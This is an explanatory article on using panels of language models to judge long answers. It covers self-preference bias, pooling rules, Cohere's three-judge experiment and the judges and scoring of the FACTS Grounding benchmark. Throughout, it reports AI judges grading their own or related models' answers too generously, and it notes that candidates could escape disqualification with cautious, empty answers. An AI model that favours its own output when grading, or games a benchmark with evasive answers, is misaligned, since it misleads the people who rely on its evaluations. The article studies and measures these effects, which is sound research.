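# Panels of three language models as judges of long-form answers, and the self-preference they bring in

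## How language models grade long answers, and what self-preference means

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can grade answers as well as write them. To compare models, researchers give several of them the same questions and prompt a model to grade the answers. The model that grades is the judge, and the models whose answers it grades are candidates. The strongest available judge is often also a candidate, or comes from the same company as one, and it may grade its own or its company's answers too generously. Some makers of benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers) therefore use a panel of several judges, often three from different companies. The judges grade the same answers separately, and the makers then pool the results. Researchers have studied since 2023 how large this favouritism is and how much of it a panel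 removes, and they still disagree about both.

### Why long answers need a judge at all

A short answer is easy to mark. If the question is what year the Berlin Wall fell, a program can look for "1989". A long answer can't be checked this way, because two good summaries of the same report may share few phrases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the older automatic measures, which count overlap in wording with a reference text, as ineffective for open-ended questions.

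Long answers also contain many claims. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies and had people split them into single facts. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 155 words and 34.7 facts. A typical sentence held four or five facts, and 40% of sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with ones it did not. A single verdict on the whole answer loses most of this detail. If every fact must be correct, an answer that is two-thirds right scores zero, the same as one that is one-tenth right.

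People can check long answers, but the work is slow and expensive, and on hard material their verdicts are less reliable than the phrase "human-verified" suggests. Using freelancers paid $15 to $25 an hour, checking cost $4 per biography, so the 6,500 answers that Min and colleagues went on to grade by machine would have cost about $26,000 to check by hand. Biographies checked against Wikipedia are also an easy case. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, studied research reports written by AI agents that search the literature, where a single claim can take hours to verify and a report may contain hundreds. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields and hid test claims with known status among the rest. Working unaided, the specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after four rounds of judging evidence presented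 by AI agents.

### Three ways to grade one answer

An invented museum notice reads, "Open Tuesday to Sunday, 10 to 5. Adults $12, children under six free." A visitor asks when she can come with her four-year-old and what it will cost. One model gives a full answer, saying that they can come Tuesday to Sunday from 10 to 5, that she will pay $12 and her child nothing, and that parking is free. Another gives a brief answer, saying that they can come Tuesday to Sunday and the child gets in free. The brief answer is grounded, meaning the notice supports everything in it, but it omits the hours and the adult price. The full answer is more useful, but the notice doesn't mention parking.

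In single-answer grading, the judge reads one answer and returns a number or a pass/fail verdict. If the judge is told to fail any answer with an ungrounded claim, the full answer fails and the brief answer passes. If it is asked to rate general helpfulness from 1 to 10 instead, it might give the full answer an 8 and the brief answer a 6.

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The fuller answer probably wins. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since nine candidates make 36 pairs for every question. The order of the answers also affects the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. They addressed this by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if both runs agreed.

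A rubric is a list, written in advance, of yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. For the museum question, the answer must give the days, the hours, the adult price and the free entry for the child, and add nothing the notice lacks. The full answer meets four of these five criteria and the brief answer three. Real rubrics can be far longer. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's benchmark for questions about office files, which has 5,414 criteria for its 120 expert-level questions, about 45 each. Its judges never see the source file. Experts have already verified each claim, so the judge only has to decide whether the answer states it. This is a much narrower job than grading a whole answer, but it shifts the work to whoever writes the list, and a list made up only of facts to include would miss the free parking.

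So which of the two answers ranks higher depends on the format, even without bias. The format also affects how much a judge's bias can change the result. If the judge wrote the full answer itself, only the last of the five criteria gives it an error to overlook. In a pairwise comparison, a slight preference for its own answer can change the entire verdict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges favoured their own answers in all three formats, and by far the most in pairwise comparison.

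### Quality, severity and self-preference

A judge's severity is how low it scores all candidates compared with other judges. On the office benchmark, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro applied stricter criteria than GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 did to the same answers. Changing the judge can therefore change a score even when the answers stay the same, which makes a change in score ambiguous. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) is about this problem.

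Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own answers higher than their quality warrants, beyond any leniency it shows to all answers. Family preference is the same tendency toward answers from other models in the same developer's line, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro grades Gemini 1.5 Flash. To study family preference separately, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has no judge score its own output.

An invented example shows why the definition needs its qualifications. Two models, Alder and Birch, each judge their own answers and the other's. The table gives the percentage of answers each judge passed.

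| | Alder's answers | Birch's answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge Alder | 90 | 80 |
| Judge Birch | 76 | 74 |

Alder passes 90% of its own answers, but comparing that figure with the others in its row or column doesn't measure self-preference. Across the row, Alder passes 80% of Birch's answers, 10 points fewer than its own. Some of that gap may reflect quality, because Birch as judge also passes more of Alder's answers than its own. Down the column, Birch passes 76% of Alder's answers, 14 points fewer than Alder does. Some of that gap may reflect leniency, because Alder also passes more of Birch's answers than Birch does.

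A simple model separates the pieces:

score = baseline + candidate's quality − judge's severity + bonus if the judge wrote the answer

Subtracting one row's gap from the other gives (90 − 80) − (76 − 74) = 8. Quality and severity cancel, leaving the sum of Alder's bonus for itself and Birch's bonus for itself. If the two bonuses are equal, each is 4 points. Without its bonus, Birch would have given its own answers 70. Alder's 90 for its own answers is 20 points higher, of which 6 come from better quality, 10 from Alder's greater leniency and 4 from self-preference.

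The four judgements cannot show how the 8 points of self-preference divide between Alder and Birch, so any split is an assumption. Alder's answers are only 2 points better than Birch's if all 8 points come from Alder, but 10 points better if all 8 come from Birch. A third judge with no tie to either model would help even before any scores are averaged, because the gap between its scores for the two models directly estimates the difference in quality.

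Two other methods avoid this problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, takes each answer and compares the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from outside judges. This removes the effect of the answer's quality and of any uniform difference in severity, since a judge that grades every answer lower still ranks them in the same order. But ranks are coarse. If the invented table held the grades for a single question, both judges would rank Alder first and the measure would show no self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) counts only cases where the judge's own answer is the worse one, since a judge that prefers its own better answer has made no mistake. It tests whether the judge picks its own answer more often than it picks a similarly poor answer from another model.

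### The first measurement, and a tighter one

Zheng and colleagues were the first to measure the effect, in 2023. They called it "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions covering writing, mathematics, coding and other fields. Six models answered them: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three smaller open models. Language models then judged pairs of answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time when ties were left out, compared with 81% agreement among the voters. This result helped popularize the method.

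To test for self-preference, Zheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate under a given judge with its win rate under human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. This design deals with both confounds of the Alder and Birch table, because human votes stand in for quality and a judge that must choose between two answers cannot be lenient to both. But the judges also favoured some models other than themselves, which looks more like a preference for certain kinds of answer than for their own answers as such. Zheng and colleagues wrote that, with limited data and small differences, their study could not determine whether the models had a self-preference bias. They added that a controlled experiment is hard because an answer cannot easily be rewritten in another model's style without changing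 its quality.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing prose with lists of story elements. Ten models each chose 20 elements from a common pool of 200, thirty times. Every model then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. The grades form a real version of the invented table, with ten rows and ten columns. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher averages. Kimi K2.6 had the widest gap, 4.88 for its own selections and 3.79 for others', but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Grok 4.3 gave its own selections a lower average than others', 3.68 against 4.35. Severity also varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.7 giving other models' selections an average of 3.50 and Mistral Large 3 giving them 6.02.

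Chae and colleagues then fitted a statistical model with much the same terms as the equation above. The average bonus judges gave their own selections was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 without two that gave nearly everything the same grades, so the estimate depends heavily on whether those two are included. A version that keeps all ten and lets the bonus vary by judge puts the average between −0.08 and 0.44, which is compatible with no bias or a moderate one. A list of story elements also has no writing style for a judge to recognise, so the result is weak evidence about prose. It does show how much of a raw gap can come from quality and severity. The other half of the experiment found a clear bias. Judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher than selections labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them.

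### Pooling three judges

In the museum example, a panel of three models grades the full answer, with an instruction to fail anything ungrounded. Two judges fail the answer because of the parking claim. The third judge, which wrote the answer, passes it. The panel's verdict depends on the pooling rule. The same is true in the reverse case, where one strict judge fails an answer that the other two pass.

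| Pooling rule | One passes, two fail | Two pass, one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (pass = 1, fail = 0) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Majority vote | Fail | Pass |
| Pass only if all three pass | Fail | Fail |
| Fail only if all three fail | Pass | Pass |

When the panel averages its three judges' verdicts, each judge counts for a third. If one judge passes 9 percentage points more of its own answers than it should, the pooled score for those answers rises by 3 points. Under a majority vote, a judge's self-preference has no effect when the other two judges agree, but its vote decides the result when they split. The size of the remaining bias therefore depends on how often the other two disagree.

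Requiring all three judges to agree lets one judge decide the result. The harshest judge can reject an answer alone if all three must pass it, while any judge can prevent its own answer from being rejected if all three must fail it. The second rule makes sense when a benchmark is meant to reject only hopeless answers. FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark that Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, uses it for this purpose. Three judges must agree before an answer is disqualified for failing to address the request, but the factuality score is a mean.

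The office benchmark takes a majority vote on each criterion. When scores can take more than two values, the median similarly limits the effect of one unusually harsh judge. For example, grades of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.57 but a median of 0.7. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated legal consultations, uses the median of three judges, or the mean of two when it excludes a judge from the candidate's own company. All of these rules work best when judges make different mistakes, and Yang and colleagues found that majority votes added little when the judges' errors coincided.

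## The 2024 experiment that replaced one large judge with three small ones

In early 2024 GPT-4 was the usual choice of judge. It was expensive, and it often graded answers from other versions of itself. That April, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the language-model company Cohere tried a panel of three smaller models in its place. They reported in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) that the panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did, showed less self-preference and cost seven to eight times less. Later studies of panels often start from this result, although the models in it are now long out of date.

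### Why different families

The idea comes from human grading, where pooling several people's marks for the same item evens out individual taste and error. Verga and colleagues expected the same from language models, provided the models came from different companies. Their panel had three small models: Command R from Cohere (their own company), Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) had already used several judges to reduce self-preference, but those judges were all large models and only compared pairs of answers.

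Using judges from different families only partly offsets their bias. Averaging the three scores leaves a third of the bonus each judge gives itself. If those bonuses are equal, the three judges gain no advantage over one another, but they still score higher than an equally good model whose company has no judge on the panel. In this experiment, the French company Mistral had no judge on the panel, which is why Verga and colleagues included its models as candidates.

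### Six datasets and two ways of voting

Five of the six datasets contained factual questions with short reference answers. For Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the candidate answered from ten snippets of Wikipedia. For Bamboogle and a second selection from HotpotQA, it had to run several searches and combine the results. Each judge was given the question, the candidate's answer and the reference answer, and marked the candidate's answer right or wrong. The panel's verdict was the majority vote of its judges.

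The sixth dataset, Arena-Hard, had no reference answers. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of 500 demanding prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A judge compared each candidate's answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and graded the comparison on a five-point scale. For this dataset, the panel's score was the average of its three judges' grades, because with five options they often reached no majority.

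### Agreement with people, and what it cost

For the factual questions, Cohere's professional annotators decided whether each answer contained the reference answer. Verga and colleagues then measured how well each judge matched them, using Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. If a person and a judge each pass 80% of answers, by chance they would both pass 64% and both fail 4%, and so agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, that is 22 points above chance out of a possible 32, so kappa is 0.69.

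| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text search for the reference answer | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but so did Haiku and GPT-3.5 individually, and on Natural Questions so did the text search. Beating GPT-4 is therefore poor evidence that pooling judges helps. A better test is to compare the panel with its best member. The panel was ahead by 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, but behind Haiku by 0.006 on HotpotQA. TriviaQA had 316 graded answers, so the 0.004 lead there amounts to about one verdict. On the two datasets that required several searches, the panel trailed its best member by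 0.002 and 0.015. Kohli (2026) later found, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, that the best judge in a larger panel matched or beat the whole panel.

Verga and colleagues had a reasonable defence of the panel, since no single judge was best on all five question sets. Haiku was best on three and Command R on the other two. Someone without human verdicts can't know which judge to pick, and the panel was never more than 0.015 below the best one.

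Together, the three small models cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. The saving came from using small models, since any one of them alone would have cost even less than all three.

### The ranking of nine chatbots

Verga and colleagues used each judge to rank nine models on Arena-Hard and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on visitors' votes. One measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The panel scored 0.778 and GPT-4 scored 0.667. Their Pearson correlations were 0.917 and 0.817.

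Nine models make only 36 pairs. The panel's tau of 0.778 means that it had four pairs in the wrong order, and GPT-4's tau of 0.667 means that it had six. Much of the difference involves one model, GPT-4-0314, which voters ranked fourth. GPT-4 ranked it second, which puts at least two pairs in the wrong order, and the panel ranked it fifth, which puts at least one in the wrong order. Without that model, GPT-4 has at most four errors and the panel at most three. Some of the panel's ranks are also uncertain, because the models it ranked second, third and fourth scored between 55.9 and 57.6, each with a margin of two or three points.

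Verga and colleagues took GPT-4's placement of its relative, GPT-4-0314, as a clear case of bias. It may be, but the voters' ranking is an imperfect standard because it covers all kinds of prompts, while Arena-Hard has only demanding ones. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) found that voters' preferences change with difficulty. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, was about level with GPT-4-0314 on English prompts in general but ranked much lower on hard ones. So GPT-4-0314 may have deserved better than fourth place on Arena-Hard.

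The panel could also have favoured models related to its judges, since seven of the nine candidates came from the same three companies as the judges. For six candidates, the panel's scores can be compared with those Arena-Hard's makers had published from a GPT-4 judge. Both sets of scores are win rates against GPT-4-0314, whose own score is fixed at 50.

| Candidate | GPT-4 as judge | Panel | Change |
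|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Command R | 17.0 | 48.0 | +31.0 |
| Command R+ | 33.1 | 57.1 | +24.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 31.9 | 49.0 | +17.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5 | 55.9 | +14.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8 | 57.6 | +10.8 |
| Mistral Large | 37.7 | 43.7 | +6.0 |

Cohere's two models gained the most under the panel, which included a Cohere judge, but models can make large gains without being related to a judge. When Li, Chiang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus as judge, Claude models rose by 11 to 17 points, and two unrelated open models rose by 22 or more. Opus rarely rated one answer much worse than another, and such leniency helps weak candidates most. Command R+ and Mistral Medium make a fairer comparison because they started almost level, and Command R+ gained about 7 points more. Bias from the Command R judge could explain the difference, but so could the new answers that Verga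 and colleagues generated for these models.

### The evidence on self-preference

More direct evidence comes from Bamboogle and the second HotpotQA set. For each candidate, Verga and colleagues subtracted the percentage of answers that people passed from the percentage that a judge passed. The standard deviation of these differences was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the largest of any judge.

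This measure usefully ignores how strict a judge is overall, since a judge whose pass rate is 5 points too high for every model has a spread of zero. But it includes every other kind of error as well as self-preference, and pooling reduces random error even if no judge favours itself. The kappas for these two datasets include no GPT-4 judge, so the panel seems to have an advantage here over its own members, not over the large judge it was meant to replace.

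On Bamboogle, each model's score exceeded its score from human judges by the most when the model judged itself. General leniency can't explain this, because a single lenient judge would have given all three models their largest excess. Luck is harder to rule out. If no judge favoured itself and the judges' errors were independent, the probability of this pattern would be at most 1 in 27. This suggests self-preference, but Bamboogle has only 125 questions, and Verga and colleagues reported the pattern only for that dataset.

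### How much depended on the prompt

Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4, the strongest model in the experiment, judged poorly because it brought in outside knowledge when the job was only to match two texts. Some of the human verdicts make this plausible. Asked when "End of the Road" came out, one candidate listed two films and two songs with that title and asked which was meant. The human verdict was "correct" because the list included the reference date. A judge that considered whether the question could be answered without that clarification might well fail the response.

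GPT-4's kappa on Natural Questions varied across the several prompts tested. It was 0.518 with no worked examples, 0.627 with the standard prompt, which had examples, and 0.725 with a version that included an instruction not to overthink. Changing the prompt alone therefore moved GPT-4's kappa by 0.207, more than the 0.136 that had separated it from the panel's.

The prompt that helped GPT-4 made other judges worse. GPT-3.5 fell to 0.509 and pulled the panel down to 0.699, below both GPT-4 and Haiku, which reached 0.757. When the panel and GPT-4 each use their better prompt, the panel still leads by 0.038, so nearly three quarters of its original lead came from the prompt.

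GPT-3.5's collapse also shows how one failing judge can affect a small panel. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, studied this problem in panels that average their judges' scores. The smallest of their 13 judges gave unreadable output for 33% of the answers in one multilingual test, and a typical grading program records such output as a zero. They recommend a form of median instead of the mean, though they also found that three judges are enough to get most of the benefit of a larger panel.

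### From short facts to long answers

The case for mixing families applies to long answers better than the case for small judges does. A judge with a third of the vote has less power to favour its own answers, however long they are. But most of the agreement figures come from checking whether a text, often several sentences long, contains one short fact. The museum answer with the invented free parking would pass that test, because it contains everything the visitor asked for. Arena-Hard is the only one of the six datasets with open-ended answers and no reference, and the panel's lead on it was two pairs out of 36.

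It is also less obvious which people a judge of long answers should agree with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers.

Some of the benefits of pooling verdicts don't require a second model family. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a small model that judged each item eight times using explicit criteria. It matched eight verdicts from the full-size model at about a quarter of the cost. Repetition evens out random errors but can't remove self-preference, since the same model would favour its own answers every time.

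Small judges can match a large one on longer text when they have a reference solution. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges 200 proofs, each with a correct solution for comparison. Three cheap models voting by majority matched the human pass/fail decision 85.5% of the time, as often as Claude Opus 4.7, and cost $1.73 instead of $32.45. The best of the three did slightly better alone, for $0.32, although a different one was best on the full set of 1,000 proofs. The large judges were still more accurate at ranking proofs by quality. Grayzel also cites work by Naik and colleagues in which cheap judges without a reference solution were about 10% less accurate than large ones.

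Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested panels without a reference. They checked whether a judge still preferred the same answer when the order of the two answers was reversed, which measures consistency, not accuracy. On closely matched answers, a panel of three weaker models changed its preference in 40.0% of pairs, compared with 41.5% for its best member. The rate was 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and 24.5% for a panel that combined it with two other strong models.

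## FACTS Grounding: how the panel scores an answer, and why three judges became two

In December 2024, eight months after the Cohere experiment, Google DeepMind gave a panel the harder task of scoring long answers without a reference answer. In its FACTS Grounding benchmark, the judges have only the document that the answer should be based on. The three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were large models that the benchmark also evaluated. Like Cohere, DeepMind chose judges from different companies to offset family preference, as its launch post, *FACTS Grounding* (2024), explains. A year later, DeepMind replaced the three judges with two.

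### From a document to three verdicts

Each of the benchmark's 1,719 questions consists of a document, a user's request and an instruction to answer only from the document. The longest documents have 32,000 tokens, roughly 20,000 words, but the average is about 2,500 tokens. The documents cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail, and most requests are to find facts or to find and summarize them. The question writers had to avoid questions that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. DeepMind published 860 questions and kept 859 private so that nobody could tune a model to the whole set.

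One of the public questions comes with a document listing money-saving tips for college students and asks for some of them. Suppose a model writes the four sentences below, and the document contains the first two tips but no figure for the savings.

| Sentence in the invented answer | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Take the bus instead of driving. | Supported |
| Buy your clothes second-hand. | Supported |
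| Students who do both save about $1,200 a year. | Unsupported |
| Good luck with your budget! | Needs no support |

Gemini and GPT-4o each receive the request, the document and the answer, and label every sentence of the answer. The labels include "supported" and "contradictory", which means that the document says the opposite. For each sentence with either of these labels, the judge must quote the passage that supports or contradicts it. Both judges must be very strict and may use only trivial outside knowledge. Claude has a simpler prompt, under which it marks each sentence accurate or inaccurate and then gives a final verdict.

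A single ungrounded claim fails the whole answer, so the $1,200 sentence is enough to fail this one, even if the figure is true. Each judge returns its own pass or fail.

This rule penalizes long answers. If 99% of a model's sentences are grounded and its errors fall at random, about 90% of its ten-sentence answers will pass, but only 74% of its thirty-sentence answers. The rule also magnifies the judges' mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of grounded sentences will fail about a tenth of fully grounded ten-sentence answers and a quarter of thirty-sentence ones. Two judges that differ only slightly in how they read sentences can therefore give very different scores.

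### Choosing a prompt for each judge

Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each judge. With the simplest, the judge gave one verdict on the whole answer. With another, it judged each sentence in a separate query. The four-label prompt came in three versions, including a milder one and one with a second check on whether the quoted passage supported the sentence. They compared the prompts on 402 answers that people had already labelled, but the published error rates fit 406 answers (344 good and 62 bad). The counts given here follow from those rates.

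Plain accuracy would have been a poor basis for the choice. A judge that passed every answer would have been right 85% of the time, more often than Claude (83.5%) or GPT-4o (80.5%) with the prompts they ended up with. Jacovi and colleagues chose by macro-F1 instead, which gives passes and fails equal importance however rare one of them is:

F1 for fails = 2 × bad answers the judge failed / (all answers the judge failed + all bad answers)

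macro-F1 = (F1 for fails + F1 for passes) / 2

With its best prompt, Gemini marked 45 answers as fails, and 27 of those were actually bad. There were 62 bad answers in all, so its F1 for fails is 2 × 27 / (45 + 62), or 50.5%. Its F1 for passes is 92.5%, and the mean of the two is 71.5%. A judge that passed every answer would get a mean of 45.9%.

| Judge | Chosen prompt | Macro-F1 | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed |
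|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Four labels | 71.47 | 35 of 62 (56%) | 18 of 344 (5%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Accurate or inaccurate | 70.24 | 28 of 62 (45%) | 39 of 344 (11%) |
| GPT-4o | Four labels | 69.68 | 20 of 62 (32%) | 59 of 344 (17%) |

The three judges have almost the same macro-F1 score but make very different errors. Gemini hardly ever fails a good answer, but it passes more than half of the bad ones. GPT-4o catches two thirds of the bad answers but also fails one good answer in six. Gemini passed 89% of the set, Claude 82% and GPT-4o 75%, while people passed 85%.

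Much of Gemini's apparent leniency and GPT-4o's apparent strictness depends on the prompt. With a separate query for each sentence, Claude's macro-F1 was 68.85, only 1.4 points lower than with the winning prompt. Claude would then have passed 69% of the answers instead of 82%, making it the strictest judge on the panel. Gemini, given Claude's prompt, passed 97%.

The results also depend on the measure. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good answers that a judge passes and the share of bad answers that it fails. GPT-4o gets 75% on it, Claude 72% and Gemini 69%, the reverse of their order on macro-F1. Claude's separate-query prompt would have beaten the prompt chosen for it by more than six points on balanced accuracy. Neither measure is wrong, but 62 bad answers are a small sample for deciding how strict a public leaderboard should be.

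Some independent evidence suggests that the test was at least roughly right. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used a slightly adapted version of the four-label prompt to test GPT-4o on four other collections of human-labelled summaries. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents that a search finds.) GPT-4o's balanced accuracy averaged 76.6%, close to the 75.3% in DeepMind's own test. It dropped to 65.9% on FaithBench, a collection of summaries chosen because automatic checkers disagreed about them.

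### How the judges' errors shrink the gaps between models

These error rates also give a rough idea of what a FACTS Grounding score means. If a judge makes the same kinds of error with every candidate, then

pass rate = share of answers that are good × share of good answers the judge passes + share of answers that are bad × share of bad answers the judge passes

A candidate whose answers were all grounded would score 95% from Gemini, 89% from Claude and 83% from GPT-4o, an average of 89%. A candidate that never gave a grounded answer would still average 45%. These averages are only 44 points apart, so a real difference of 10 points between two candidates appears as about 4.4.

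This makes favouritism more serious than its size in points suggests. If a judge favouring its own answers adds one point to a model's average, that point offsets more than two points of real quality.

These figures are approximate, because the error rates surely differ somewhat from one candidate to another. If they are roughly right, scores should spread out most under GPT-4o, the judge that best separates good answers from bad ones by this calculation, and least under Gemini. The leaderboard shows this pattern. Before disqualifications, the gap between the highest and lowest of the nine candidates on the public questions was 31.9 points under GPT-4o, 24.6 under Claude and 22.2 under Gemini.

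### Answers that avoid the question

A model can avoid ungrounded claims by leaving things out, as the brief museum answer did. In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a report. The answer is only that wind is renewable and clean but has some challenges.

The same three models also judge whether an answer addresses the request. Following the prompt, each model lists the user's instructions, ranks them by importance, compares the answer with a baseline answer to the same request, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. The benchmark disqualifies an answer only if all three judges find major issues, and a disqualified answer counts as a fail with every judge.

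The judges are not good at deciding whether an answer is adequate. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on another 450 labelled answers, and the best macro-F1 scores were 60.88 for Claude, 56.28 for Gemini and 55.16 for GPT-4o. All three did better when they saw the request without the document. The error rates imply 150 answers of one kind and 300 of the other, and the 150 were almost certainly the inadequate ones, since the benchmark disqualifies so few answers. If so, Claude missed 94 of them, Gemini 111 and GPT-4o 121.

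The panel rejects an answer only if all three judges find it inadequate, so it caught at most the 29 inadequate answers that GPT-4o caught, fewer than one in five. For the same reason, it rejected at most 16 of the 300 adequate ones. That suits a rule meant to remove only the worst answers, but a model could often avoid rejection by giving cautious answers with little content.

Disqualification lowered the candidates' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8 to 82.9 and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which fell from 85.6 to 83.6. The margins of error were about 1.8 points, so neither lead is strong evidence that one model is better.

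### From verdicts to a ranking

A judge's score for a candidate is the percentage of the candidate's answers that the judge passed, after disqualifications. The panel's score is the mean over the three judges and over the public and private questions. The calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental is as follows.

| Questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
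| Public | 86.4 | 77.4 | 84.8 | 82.9 |
| Private | 89.3 | 77.2 | 86.3 | 84.3 |
| Both | | | | 83.6 |

The mean gives more influence to a judge whose scores are widely spread, and here that is GPT-4o again. As a check, Jacovi and colleagues made a second ranking based on the order of the scores, not their size. They ranked the nine candidates separately for each judge on each half of the questions, then combined the six rankings with a Condorcet method, which compares candidates two at a time and prefers the one placed higher in most of the rankings.

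The combined ranking matched the order of the mean scores exactly. The match is a little less impressive because some tie-breaking rule must have decided both first place and last. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental is above Gemini 1.5 Flash in three of the six rankings and below it in the other three, and the bottom two models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, are tied in the same way. The method also doesn't correct for self-preference, because a judge that ranks its own answers too high still produces two of the six rankings.

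### New judges in December 2025

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced a second version of FACTS Grounding as one of four benchmarks of factual accuracy. Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science competitions, now runs the tests and holds the private questions. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), the new version keeps the same documents and requests, but the judges are now Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and they use a revised prompt.

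Cheng and colleagues chose the pair on 320 labelled answers. The published rates fit 252 good answers and 68 bad ones.

| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1 | Bad answers passed (of 68) | Good answers failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Revised | 65.33 | 35 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | Revised | 65.18 | 22 | 69 |
| GPT-5 | Original | 61.83 | 49 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 59.73 | 48 | 29 |
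| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Original | 56.89 | 58 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 53.15 | 49 | 54 |

All three old judges did much worse than they had a year earlier. GPT-4o passed 71% of the bad answers, up from 32% in the first test, and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed nearly everything. This is most likely because the new set contains answers from newer models, whose mistakes are harder to spot, although the labelling may also have become stricter. By the calculation used above, the old panel's scores on these answers would have spanned only 13 points from the worst quality to the best. The new pair's scores span 36, which is a strong reason for replacing the old judges.

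The test is a much weaker reason for having no judge from Anthropic. Google and OpenAI each had new models in the comparison, but the only Claude was still the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet, and it was tested only with the original prompt. Even GPT-5 needed the revised prompt to get past 62. It is also unclear which original prompt Claude received, because the first version had used two and Cheng and colleagues mention only one. If it was the four-label prompt, Claude had already done badly with it in the first test, where it scored 56.04. A current Claude with a suitable prompt might have been as good as the other two.

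The revised prompt, which Cheng and colleagues call a slight modification, made GPT-5 a far stricter judge. GPT-5 passed 88% of the answers with the original prompt and 64% with the revised one, while people passed 79%. With the revised prompt, GPT-5 caught 27 more bad answers but also failed 51 more good ones. If the two judges treat other answers the same way, a perfect candidate would now average about 78%.

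Scores from the second version therefore can't be compared with scores from the first, even though the questions are identical. The benchmark-tracking site LLM Stats lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3% on its *FACTS Grounding* page, apparently under the old judges, while Cheng and colleagues give it 69.9%.

Their leaderboard has 15 models. These are the best six on grounding, and the better of the two Grok models.

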